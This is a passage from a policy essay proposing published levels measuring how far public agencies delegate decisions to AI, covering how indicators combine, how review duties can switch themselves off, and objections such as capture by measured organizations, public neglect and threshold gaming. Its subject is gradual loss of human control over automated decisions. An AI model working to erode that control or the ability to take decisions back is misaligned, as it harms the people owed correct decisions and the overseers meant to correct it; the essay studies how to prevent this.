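Both rules can also hide an important change. If the time needed to restore manual operation rose from 6 to 20 weeks, that indicator would move to level 3. The average would rise only to 2.33, which still rounds to 2, and the worst indicator would remain at 3. Both headline levels would stay the same even though the agency had become much less able to take decisions back.

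A duty triggered by one level can also lower the level and so end itself. Suppose the system at a similar agency decides 60% of claims alone, which is level 3. Once people review its 12,000 refusals, the share decided without review falls to 48%, which is level 2. If the duty to review then lapses, the share returns to 60% and the level to 3. A de-escalation rule could prevent this by calculating the level as though the extra reviews were not taking place.

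The best arrangement here is to publish the three readings separately and attach a duty to each. A high share of unreviewed decisions would require random audits, and a slow return to manual operation would require more training and rehearsals. If the law requires a single headline level, the worst-indicator rule is safer, at least until the audit is complete, because a mistaken level 3 costs 49 salaries for a few months, while a mistaken level 2 leaves well over a thousand people a month without money they are owed.

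### Objections to building one

The simplest objection is that any scale would be premature, because researchers don't yet agree on what influence is or where the thresholds belong. In *The AI Power Disparity Index*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a composite measure of the power that companies, governments, civil society and others hold over AI, but have so far developed only its conceptual framework. They cite official guidance that a badly built index can mislead and invite simplistic conclusions. They also list measuring power by a single number as a common mistake.

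This is a strong reason not to announce levels for most domains now, but only a weak argument against collecting data. An agency can find out this year how long manual processing takes, but it may not be able to once its last experienced caseworker has retired. Governments could publish indicators for several years before anyone turned them into levels.

A second worry is that the organizations being measured could capture the scale. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites research finding that when regulations rely on a specific metric, such as a crash-test dummy, organizations without strong internal alignment mostly optimize for the test and neglect the broader aim. A benefits agency could likewise meet a target for human review by paying clerks to click "approve". Suppliers could also lobby over the thresholds, and a government that wanted cheap automation would be assessing its own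 performance.

Outside auditors could make this harder by inserting deliberately wrong decisions and counting how many the reviewers catch. People, not AI, should rate a random sample of the records. But according to a comment on the measurement post, staged tests can miss institutional failures, such as managers who know about a fault and delay fixing it because they fear liability. Capture is probably the most serious objection, and these protections would reduce it but not remove it.

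People might also ignore the scale. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that visible crises keep drawing governments' attention away from the slow loss of human influence. One anonymous participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, expected the loss of human agency to be highly neglected over the next five years. A scale that depended on public alarm would probably be neglected too. One that changed the duties of a few hundred officials and suppliers could work even if most people had never heard of it, as long as legislators didn't quietly repeal those duties.

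Jedlička's work suggests the opposite risk, that people might take the scale too seriously. He describes how a false belief that a bank is failing can make it fail, and notes that economic indices can help create what they are supposed to measure. Managers who read that most of their competitors had reached AL4 might hurry to catch up. Publishing what happened to the services that delegated most, including their errors and costs, would give managers something besides their competitors' levels to base decisions on.

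The last objection is that levels would give agencies permission to delegate more decisions to AI. An agency that has automated 68% of its decisions could treat the 75% threshold as permission to automate another 6%, since its level wouldn't change at 74%. Legislators could weaken this incentive by requiring the agency to justify every increase, whatever its level, and by making audits cost more with each percentage point. They could also ban full automation of some decisions, separately from the scale.

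Some agencies would still delegate up to the 75% threshold. But without a scale they would have no threshold, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to reward organizations that find ways around limits on delegation. With the threshold, a legislature could at least see which agencies had stopped just below it.
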